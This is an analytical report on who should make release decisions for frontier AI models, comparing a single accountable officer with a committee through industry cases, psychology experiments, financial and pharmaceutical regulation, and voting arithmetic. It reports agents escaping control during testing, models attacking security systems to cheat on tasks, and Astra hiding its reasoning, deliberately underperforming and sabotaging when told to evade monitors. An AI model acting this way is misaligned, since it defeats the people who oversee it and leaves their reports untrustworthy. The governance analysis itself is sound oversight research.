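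The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes more serious allegations. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face informed it.

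The lawsuit also gives some idea of how little outsiders can see. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of the rest. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

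The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the operating company and "Does 1–100", placeholders for people or organisations the state may name later. The state has accused OpenAI of breaking internal policies but has not named any executive as responsible. If the case reaches the exchange of documents between the two sides, it could produce the first solid evidence of who approved the July test.

OpenAI handled another model more cautiously at around the same time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a small group of staff had been using a model trained for long tasks when they saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused their access and built new tests from what it had learned. Limiting internal use had kept the mistake small enough to correct, but the earlier decision to let staff use the model had relied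 on inadequate tests.

### The August pause and the release of Astra

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. This halt was separate from the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which covered the latest models intended for release and included some of Astra's training.

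Astra had no part in the attack, but on the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with stricter security controls. The company paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards, but OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. By 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, but some training and testing met the new requirements and continued. OpenAI restarted its largest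 reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

OpenAI has a reasonable case that it followed its own rule. On 7 August Astra was only possibly Critical, so the instruction to halt might not yet have applied. Even if it did, the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and the company described stricter controls that same day. It then paused the work that did not meet them. This was arguably more cautious than the framework required for a model whose level was still uncertain.

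On a stricter reading, "halt further development" is different from pausing only the parts that fail a security check. The 7 August list was also fairly general. It included isolated testing environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights, but didn't specify how strong each had to be for a Critical model. On 1 September, after the large run had restarted, OpenAI gave more detail about what it wanted safeguards to achieve. OpenAI may have had a detailed internal standard in early August, but outsiders can't check when it was finished or who approved it.

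On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in the same post it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. By OpenAI's public account, Astra therefore spent no time as a confirmed Critical model without adequate protection. That may reflect careful work in the preceding weeks, but it also means that whoever decides when the evidence is conclusive has a lot of control over whether the halt ever applies. Under the framework, the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but OpenAI didn't mention the group in its posts of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September, or in its safety summary on the day of release.

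The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks on which they could try to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With the production safeguards off, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

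On the other hand, Astra was harder to supervise. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI noted that these results came mostly from tests where it had told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules overall.

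Somebody had to decide whether the improvements outweighed this loss of visibility. The written rules assigned that judgement about residual risk to the chief executive or his designate. OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained Astra's abilities to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but this is not evidence that she made the decision.

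The public can't check the August pause independently either. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* took its detailed account from OpenAI's own post. Outside evaluators may help. According to ITPro, the non-profit METR is to assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is to look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Their reports could show whether the evidence was good, though they may not reveal who weighed it.

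OpenAI did assign one kind of decision more clearly in August. If a monitor detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. However, the post doesn't specify which of the three teams acts if they disagree.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

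In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain also said that a model that respects limits more strictly may give up too easily when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at persisting than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

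No public account identifies who made the decision. Jain's job makes it plausible that the safety systems team recommended it, but Jain might also have made it, or only explained what Altman had decided. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but there is no report that it did so. In November OpenAI cited the model as one it had held back because "we need more time to meet our safety standards", again without identifying who decided.

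It is also unclear which rule the model failed. The framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities, but Jain's reasons were about the model's conduct. OpenAI may have applied the behaviour standard it introduced after the GPT-4o update, or a newer one. Whoever made it, the decision had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic.

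Outsiders mostly welcomed the decision but complained that they could learn little about it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for "a way to determine how these decisions were made" and for independent oversight, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. Nobody outside the company can rule out a false stop from that information.

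Jackson goes further, arguing that a private company shouldn't make this decision at all because it profits from having the best model on the market. He also points to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, and an outside body running different tests found a weakness directly relevant to the decision to release it.

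### Why these cases can't rank the two forms

| Decision | Authority on paper | Who decided | Advice on record | What outsiders can verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | The joint board, by OpenAI's later description | Microsoft; no person named | None public | Microsoft's admission that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand |
| Launching the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unclear; the framework didn't track sycophancy | "We" | Testers' unease, as summarised by OpenAI | The launch, the withdrawal and OpenAI's own review |
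| Releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, May 2025 | The chief executive and the RSO jointly | Presumably those two | Test results published; internal feedback not | The policy and the published reports |
| Running the July 2026 hacking evaluation | No clear assignment in the 2025 framework | Not disclosed | Warning signs, as alleged by California | The attack and the gap in monitoring |
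| Releasing Astra, September 2026 | The chief executive or a designate, advised by the SAG | "We" | Test results published; the SAG's advice not in the announcements | The dates and OpenAI's stated reasons |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The chief executive or a designate; the SSC can halt a release | Not disclosed | Jain's public explanation | That OpenAI withheld the model |

In these cases, Microsoft bypassed a review, someone at OpenAI overruled testers who turned out to be right, and OpenAI ran dangerous tests without saying clearly in public who was responsible for approving them. All three failures can happen under an accountable officer or a safety committee. A team can start a test without asking an officer as easily as without asking a committee, and either one can prefer encouraging data to a tester's hunch.

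A fair comparison would need cases in which an officer and a committee faced similar models with similar evidence. These cases differ in company, type of risk and stage of development, and most combine an officer with a committee. In none did a committee clearly make the final decision by itself. Google DeepMind's councils come closest, but there is no comparable public account of how they handled a difficult model.

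The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Outsiders hear about decisions that ended in an incident, that a former employee complained about or that a company was happy to announce. They rarely hear when a committee privately persuades a team to delay a launch or an officer privately refuses to approve a model. A company that publishes its mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can look worse than one that doesn't.

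Even many more cases would be of limited use if companies kept writing "we decided" without saying who did. The public record on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with a chief executive accepting unwelcome advice, a safety team blocking a launch, or a board committee doing its job. Each would support a different conclusion about who should have the power to decide.

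## Reasons to give the decision to one named officer

The case for an accountable officer starts from the problem that when a company writes "we decided", nobody in particular has to explain the decision. A named officer who knows in advance that each go/no-go decision is theirs alone has a reason to read the test report closely and to ask for a missing test while there is still time to run it. They can also act quickly because they don't have to call a meeting or wait for a majority. Afterwards, a board or regulator knows whom to question, and the officer can't reply that they had private doubts but the group went ahead.

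Some of these claims about how people behave have better support than others. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s what happens when people share a duty, and they have also tested whether having to justify a decision improves it. There is less evidence about named officers in working institutions, though British banks and European medicine manufacturers have relied on them for years.

### What happens when other people could act

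In the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility, Darley and Latané staged a medical emergency (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968). Each student sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One was of a young man who said he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

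| Who the student believed could hear the seizure | Number of students | Went for help before the seizure ended | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other person | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four other people | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when the experiment ended after six minutes. Students who believed others were listening also insisted that this hadn't affected their behaviour. If committee members are equally unaware of how others' presence affects them, asking whether they feel responsible won't reveal much.

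Even if each person feels less responsible, someone can still act, because a larger group contains more people who might. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *P* of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Five listeners with a 31% chance each would give the victim an 84% chance of help by the end of the seizure, almost the same as the 85% from a single listener. But the larger group was slower. On Darley and Latané's calculations, the chance that someone had gone for help 45 seconds into the seizure was about 50% with a lone listener and zero with a group of five.

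Later experiments mostly found the same tendency. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another.

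An earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that having company made people much less likely to help when the danger seemed low, but only slightly less likely when it seemed high. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Warning signs in an AI model are often ambiguous, which makes them more like the case of the small man. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for instance, felt only that its behaviour was slightly off.

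Security camera footage provides more encouraging evidence about groups. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and nearly four of them acted to calm the conflict or help a victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

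This doesn't contradict the laboratory experiments, because the recordings can't show whether each person would have been more likely to intervene if alone. Philpot and colleagues say they didn't test that. They also counted mild interventions, such as a calming gesture, and filmed mostly in nightlife districts, where people may behave differently. But the study rules out the popular conclusion that a crowd leaves a victim without help.

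How much protection a safety committee offers depends largely on whether one member can act alone. In the street, one person stepping in may be enough, and a larger committee may offer similar protection if any member can pause a training run. If a pause requires a majority, extra members help much less, because several have to overcome their hesitation at about the same time. The experiments therefore support naming someone who must act, but they don't show that everyone else should lose the power to do so.

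### From strangers to a standing committee

Diffusion of responsibility is probably weaker in a committee reviewing a frontier model than in Darley and Latané's experiment, where strangers overheard a staged seizure. Committee members know each other, usually have days instead of seconds to act, and have been told by the company that the review is their job. They can also talk to each other, which Darley and Latané suggested might counteract the effect.

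A committee could miss something even when each member acts reasonably. Suppose eight people receive a long report on a model's hacking ability. The security specialist checks the technical results, the lawyer checks the legal duties, and each relies on the other. Perhaps nobody checks whether the summary matches the results, because everyone assumes a colleague has done it. An accountable officer would have to ask who had checked. A committee could get much of the same benefit by assigning one member to ask this and recording the answer.

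People may also join groups partly to avoid sole responsibility for a decision. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) reports two online experiments that tested this idea, with 125 and 496 participants. In each round, participants chose whether to play alone or cast one of five votes in a group. They then picked between two lotteries and saw what each would have paid. After a bad result playing alone, they were more likely to join the group for the next round.

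When participants voted with others, their choices also depended less on the lotteries' expected value and on the regret they might feel later. This supports the worry that a committee member will weigh the consequences less carefully than someone deciding alone. The support is modest because the stakes were a bonus of about a dollar or a pound, the other votes came from stored data, and there was no discussion. About half the participants also chose the same way almost every time, whatever had happened to them.

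One result favours the committee. Participants who had decided alone made worse choices just after a bad outcome than just after a good one, but a bad outcome from a group vote didn't have this effect. Feeling responsible can make an officer more careful, but it may also impair their judgement of the next model if they have recently approved one that caused an incident.

(Groups have other weaknesses, such as groupthink, in which members suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Those concern what people are willing to say to each other, not whether each feels that the duty is theirs.)

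### When having to answer improves a decision

Naming an officer does not necessarily make that person more careful. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, a large review of psychology experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) examined when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect questions from an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

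If you don't know what your questioner thinks, you have to anticipate objections from several directions, so you look for weaknesses in your own reasoning. Knowing what they want to hear makes it easier to say it, and once you have taken a public position, the easiest course is to defend it.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe evidence that accountability can make people take contrary evidence more seriously and judge probabilities more accurately. They also describe evidence that it can make people defensive, commit them further to a failing course, or lead them to avoid risk and ambiguity indiscriminately. An officer who avoided risk in this way would stop some models that should go ahead.

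Experienced professionals can also be swayed by the people they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and reports that accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to those people rather than the most accurate information. The same could easily happen at an AI company if the officer answers only to a chief executive who has already announced a launch date, because the officer would know which answer was welcome.

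Questions from several independent people would work better, provided they come before the officer has taken a position. A board member could ask in advance which result would persuade the officer to refuse the model. The officer would then have to seriously consider refusing, and would find it harder to explain away that result if it appeared. An inquiry after an incident can help establish what happened, but it gives the officer a strong reason to defend the original choice.

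It also matters whether the officer answers for the process or the outcome. An officer who answers for the process must show that they saw the right evidence, considered the objections and explained why they accepted the residual risk. An officer who answers for the outcome faces consequences that depend on what the model does. These standards can lead to different judgments of the same decision, since a careless release may cause no harm and a careful one may go badly for reasons nobody could have known.

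Holding people accountable for outcomes can encourage them to manipulate how those outcomes are measured. Tetlock and Mellers recall that Heinz, the food company, once gave division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. Some managers adjusted the timing of shipments and paid early for services they hadn't yet received, which made earnings look steady but cost the company money. If an AI developer rewarded its officer for every release without an incident, the officer might start to define "incident" more narrowly.

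People who must answer for their process may spend more effort on producing an impressive file than on understanding the model. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each clue added separately to the answer. The advantage disappeared on complex tasks, where the clues interacted. Judging a frontier model is often like the complex tasks, since skill at hacking is more dangerous in a model that can also hide what it is doing.

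Even the benefit on simple tasks is uncertain. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* tested both kinds of task and found that making people justify their judgements changed neither their accuracy nor their method. It only made them less confident.

For catastrophic risks, an officer should still answer mainly for how they made the decision, because judging them by the outcome would mean waiting for the catastrophe they are supposed to prevent. But the officer can also make smaller predictions to be checked later, such as how often users will get past a safeguard in the first month. If these predictions are repeatedly wrong, the board learns before any disaster that the officer's judgement needs attention.

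### Named managers in British finance

Britain has tried a similar approach in finance. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability after the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The resulting Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

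Under the regime, a regulator must approve people before they take certain senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. A bank therefore has to find any gap between two managers' duties before it causes a problem.

If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. It has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before it took effect. Managers therefore answer for what they did to prevent bad outcomes rather than for every bad outcome. This is closer to process accountability.

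The regime still allows collective decisions, and a bank's board remains collectively responsible for the bank. Under its published guidance, the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, assesses a senior manager who took part in such a decision by considering whether it was reasonable to decide collectively, whether the manager found out about the relevant matters beforehand, and whether they contributed with reasonable care, skill and diligence. A manager can't avoid blame simply by pointing to the vote, but one who prepared properly and argued carefully isn't automatically at fault because the committee chose badly.

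AI developers could combine a committee decision with individual accountability. A safety committee would make the go/no-go decision, and each member would still answer for a defined part of the evidence. The head of security, for example, would answer for whether the protection of the model's weights had been tested adequately.

A failed computer migration at the British bank TSB shows how a regulator can hold one officer accountable. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The board had approved the move. In 2022 regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The fine was for his own part in the preparation, not for the board's whole decision. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps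 to make sure the bank properly supervised the supplier running the migration.

When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but firms had an obvious reason to answer favourably because the Authority also ran the regime. Banks were also adapting to many other reforms after the crisis, so it is hard to know how much the regime itself changed behaviour. The survey is stronger evidence that firms found named responsibility workable than that it prevented failures.

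The regulators have fined few senior managers under the regime. If it has changed behaviour, it has probably done so more by giving managers clear duties and the prospect of having to explain themselves than by punishing them often.

### The Qualified Person who certifies medicines

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't release a batch of medicine for sale until a Qualified Person certifies it. The Qualified Person is a named specialist, normally with a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology and practical experience of testing medicines. The manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available.

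The Qualified Person may rely on records from laboratories, factories and other Qualified Persons instead of personally performing every test, but they have to make sure those records can be trusted. They then certify that the batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell it. If they fail in their duties, national authorities can take action against them and may suspend them during proceedings.

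This role closely resembles an accountable officer with the power to block a release. The person who holds it is qualified, knows exactly what their signature means, and decides before the product reaches anyone. An AI developer could use a similar role to certify that the version about to be released is the one it tested, that the promised safeguards are switched on, and that no required test is missing. Teams can easily overlook such errors when each assumes another has checked.

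But the Qualified Person answers a narrower question than an AI developer's chief executive. They check each batch against standards that others have already approved, and don't decide whether the medicine's benefits justify its risks. For medicines that go through the EU's central procedure, a committee of experts at the European Medicines Agency assesses the benefits and risks, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine.

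Frontier AI has no equally settled standard for an acceptable model. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, for example, leaves much of what counts as sufficient to the judgment of the person applying it. So although the Qualified Person is a good precedent for giving one person the final check, it is a poor one for letting one person decide how much risk the public should bear.

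Drug approval can also work without requiring a single certifier. In the United States, the rules give the power to approve or reject drugs to a company's quality control unit, which may be one person or a group. A simple comparison of this system with one that requires a single certifier would not isolate the effect of naming an individual, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

### Whether blame can deter a catastrophe

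The main objection to relying on one officer is that the threat of blame is weakest for catastrophes, which most need to be deterred. No fine or prison sentence could compensate for thousands of deaths. An officer may also think a catastrophe so unlikely that the threat hardly affects their decision. Suppose they estimate the chance at one in a thousand and expect to lose their career if it happens. Their expected loss is a thousandth of a career, while a delay may lose them a bonus or the chief executive's goodwill this month.

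Blame may also fall on the wrong person. A company could give its officer a title but no staff to check the tests, or make it clear that refusing a model would be unwelcome. If the model later caused serious harm, the company could dismiss the officer and change nothing else. The other executives might even become less careful, knowing that the officer would take the blame. In the TSB case, the regulator may have been right about Abarca's failings, but fining one executive didn't fully explain why the migration went wrong.

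These are good reasons not to rely on punishment after a catastrophe, but weaker reasons not to name an officer, because most of the benefits of naming one come before any catastrophe. The officer knows they have to read the evidence, and others know whom to ask about it. A board can also review the officer's decisions every few months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the board would almost certainly notice that a test was missing, even a mild penalty for approving a model without that test could influence the officer more than a severe punishment that will probably never come.

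The risk of scapegoating is harder to remove, but a company can reduce it by giving the officer enough power to match their responsibility. The officer needs access to the evidence, time to examine it, people who can run further tests, and the authority to refuse approval. They also need a written record of what others told them and of any request the company turned down. If a team hid a result or the chief executive refused to pay for a test, an investigator could use that record to hold those people responsible too.

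An officer who can be dismissed for an unwelcome refusal has little power to block a model, even if that power is in the job description. Before taking responsibility for the decision, a sensible candidate would ask what happened to the last person who refused to approve a model.

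## Reasons to give the decision to a committee, with the arithmetic of errors

An accountable officer who has the evidence, the time and the authority to refuse a model can still make an honest mistake about whether it should go ahead. A safety committee might make fewer such mistakes, partly because its members together know more than any one person does, and partly because members who judge the evidence separately can outvote one who is wrong.

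Judging whether a model is safe takes knowledge of several subjects. Knowing which steps in producing a pathogen are hard in practice helps in interpreting a biological weapons test. Judging a hacking test requires knowing whether a well-defended company would have noticed the attack. Someone reading a model's chain of thought needs to understand how training might have taught the model to leave things out. People spend whole careers on each of these subjects, so an officer who has mastered one must rely on colleagues for the others.

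An officer can consult specialists without giving them a vote, so the need for expertise is a better reason to involve more people than to let them decide. The case for sharing the decision depends more on how errors combine.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how a group's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its members. His theorem applies to questions with two possible answers. It assumes that every member is equally likely to be right and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

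If each member is right more than half the time, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With three people who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same question. If each member is right less than half the time, however, the majority is less likely to be right than a single member, and adding members lowers its accuracy further.

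In the theorem, all mistakes count equally. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, point out that most yes-or-no decisions allow two kinds of mistake, and that a simple majority is often the wrong threshold for such decisions. For a frontier model, the two mistakes are approving a model that should be stopped (a false go) and stopping one that should go ahead (a false stop), and one can be far worse than the other.

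### Counting approvals

Two economists, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose between good and bad projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, argued that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual mistakes add up. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, then compared three arrangements:

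- In a hierarchy, each level passes a project upwards only if it approves, so a project needs everyone's approval.
- In a polyarchy, any one unit can accept a project, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another.
- In a committee, all *n* members assess the project, and it goes ahead if at least *k* of them approve.

A two-key rule has the same effect as a hierarchy with two levels. A company can also end up with a polyarchy by accident. When Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it, one company's approval was enough in practice.

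If each member independently has a probability *p* of approving a model, the chance that at least *k* of *n* members approve is:

P(at least *k* approvals) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*, so C(5, 3) is 10. The formula gives the false-go rate when *p* is the chance that a member approves a dangerous model. If *p* is instead the chance that a member approves a safe model, the formula gives the chance that the committee approves it, and subtracting that from 1 gives the false-stop rate.

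Raising *k* makes false goes rarer and false stops more common. Adding members without raising *k* does the opposite. A company that enlarges its committee from five people to seven but still requires only three approvals makes it easier for a dangerous model to get through, even though the larger committee may look more cautious.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models (a false go) and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones (a false stop), and their mistakes are independent. One officer deciding alone has these same error rates.

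Under a two-key rule, a dangerous model proceeds only if both people are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. A safe model proceeds only if both are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the rule stops 36% of safe models.

If a committee of five decides by majority vote, a dangerous model proceeds when three, four or five members wrongly approve it. The chances of these outcomes are 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 5.12%, 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.64% and 0.2⁵ = 0.03%, which add up to about 5.8%. The chance of wrongly stopping a safe model is also about 5.8%, because each member is as likely to reject a safe model as to approve a dangerous one.

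If all five members must agree, the committee approves only 0.03% of dangerous models, but it also approves only 0.8⁵ = 33% of safe ones, and the other 67% are false stops.

Comparing these rules requires a view about how many models are dangerous and how bad each mistake is. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous and a false go costs 100 times as much as a false stop. If a false stop costs 1 unit, the average loss per model is:

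0.1 × 100 × (false-go rate) + 0.9 × 1 × (false-stop rate)

For one officer this is 2.00 + 0.18 = 2.18. The table gives the same calculation for the other rules and, for comparison, for approval by four of five and for holding back every model. The last column covers reviewers who sometimes make the same mistake together.

| Rule | False go | False stop | Expected loss, independent judgements | Expected loss, judgements shared half the time |
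| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One officer | 20% | 20% | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Two-key rule | 4% | 36% | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Hold back every model | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If reviewers judge independently, every group rule here has at most about a third of the single officer's expected loss. Most of the reduction comes from adding a second reviewer. Majority voting and unanimity have almost the same expected loss, but a company would experience them very differently, because unanimity holds back two-thirds of the safe models.

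Requiring four approvals out of five works best. Before any review, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9. A reviewer is four times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one, and four times as likely to refuse a dangerous model as a safe one, so each approval divides the odds of danger by four and each refusal multiplies them by four. Since a false go is 100 times as bad as a false stop, a model should proceed only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. After a 3–2 vote in favour, two approvals cancel the two refusals, and the remaining approval brings the odds to 1 to 36, which is too risky. After a 4–1 vote they are 1 to 576. Requiring a fifth approval would mostly stop safe models.

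This agrees with a more general result from Sah and Stiglitz. If members are no more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, and the expected damage from bad projects exceeds the expected gain from good ones, the best rule requires more than a simple majority to approve a project.

As the last row of the table shows, holding back every model would be better on these numbers than relying on one officer, because one approval from an officer who is right 80% of the time leaves the odds of danger at 1 to 36. Anyone who believes a false go is 100 times worse than a false stop should therefore want much better evidence than one such opinion. This doesn't show that developers should stop releasing models, because the harm assigned to each error is invented, and the one unit for a false stop has to cover everything the world loses when a safe model stays unused.

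### What changes the ranking

The most important factor is how much worse a false go is than the opposite mistake. This table varies only that factor and assumes independent judgements.

| Rule | Loss if a false go costs 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One officer | 0.38 | 2.18 | 20.18 |
| Two-key rule | 0.36 | 0.72 | 4.32 |
| Majority of five | 0.11 | 0.63 | 5.84 |
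| Four of five | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| All five | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

If a false go is only 10 times worse, a simple majority is clearly best, and unanimity is worse than leaving the decision to one officer. If it is 1,000 times worse, unanimity is best. A company might therefore sensibly use one rule for a small update and another for its first model at a new capability threshold.

The reviewers' accuracy matters too. An officer who erred on 5% of models would have an expected loss of about 0.55, lower than that of a majority vote among five people who each err on 20%. If a company could identify one exceptional judge of risk beforehand, it could lose accuracy by giving mediocre colleagues equal votes.

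The same calculation can account for diffusion of responsibility if we assume that people take less care when they share a decision. If a lone officer errs on 20% of models, a committee of five that decides by majority will err less often than the officer as long as each member errs on fewer than about 33% of models and their mistakes are independent.

Requiring unanimity blocks more safe models as a committee grows. With ten members of the same quality, it would stop 89% of them. Marshall and colleagues show that accuracy keeps improving with size only if the required share of approvals lies between the rate at which members approve in the bad case and the rate at which they approve in the good case. In the example, that range is 20% to 80%. With fifteen members, the best rule would require nine approvals.

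Reviewing a model also takes time and skilled people. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy saves some effort because higher levels don't have to examine projects that a lower level has rejected. But its members review a project one after another, which takes longer than having all the members of a committee review it at once.

### When reviewers share a mistake

These gains depend heavily on members judging independently, and people at the same company often don't. They may read the same report, trust the same test or have the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like. None of OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so five more people reading the results would still have had no measurement of it.

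Suppose that in half of all decisions the reviewers share one judgement, perhaps because they have all read the same flawed evaluation, and that this judgement is wrong 20% of the time. In those decisions every rule performs like a single officer, with an expected loss of 2.18. In the other half the earlier figures apply, so the overall expected loss for a majority of five is halfway between 2.18 and 0.63, or 1.41.

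The committee still does better than the officer, but it has lost about half its advantage. Adding members won't restore it. At least 10% of dangerous models will get through however many approvals the company requires, because the shared judgement is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it applies. All the voting rules are now worse than holding back every model. Even requiring four approvals out of five beats that policy only if the reviewers share a judgement on less than about 32% of occasions.

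The four-of-five rule does well because approvals from separate people provide separate evidence. If the approvals all rest on one test, the committee is counting the same evidence several times. A second evaluation designed by a different team may therefore be worth more than several extra reviewers.

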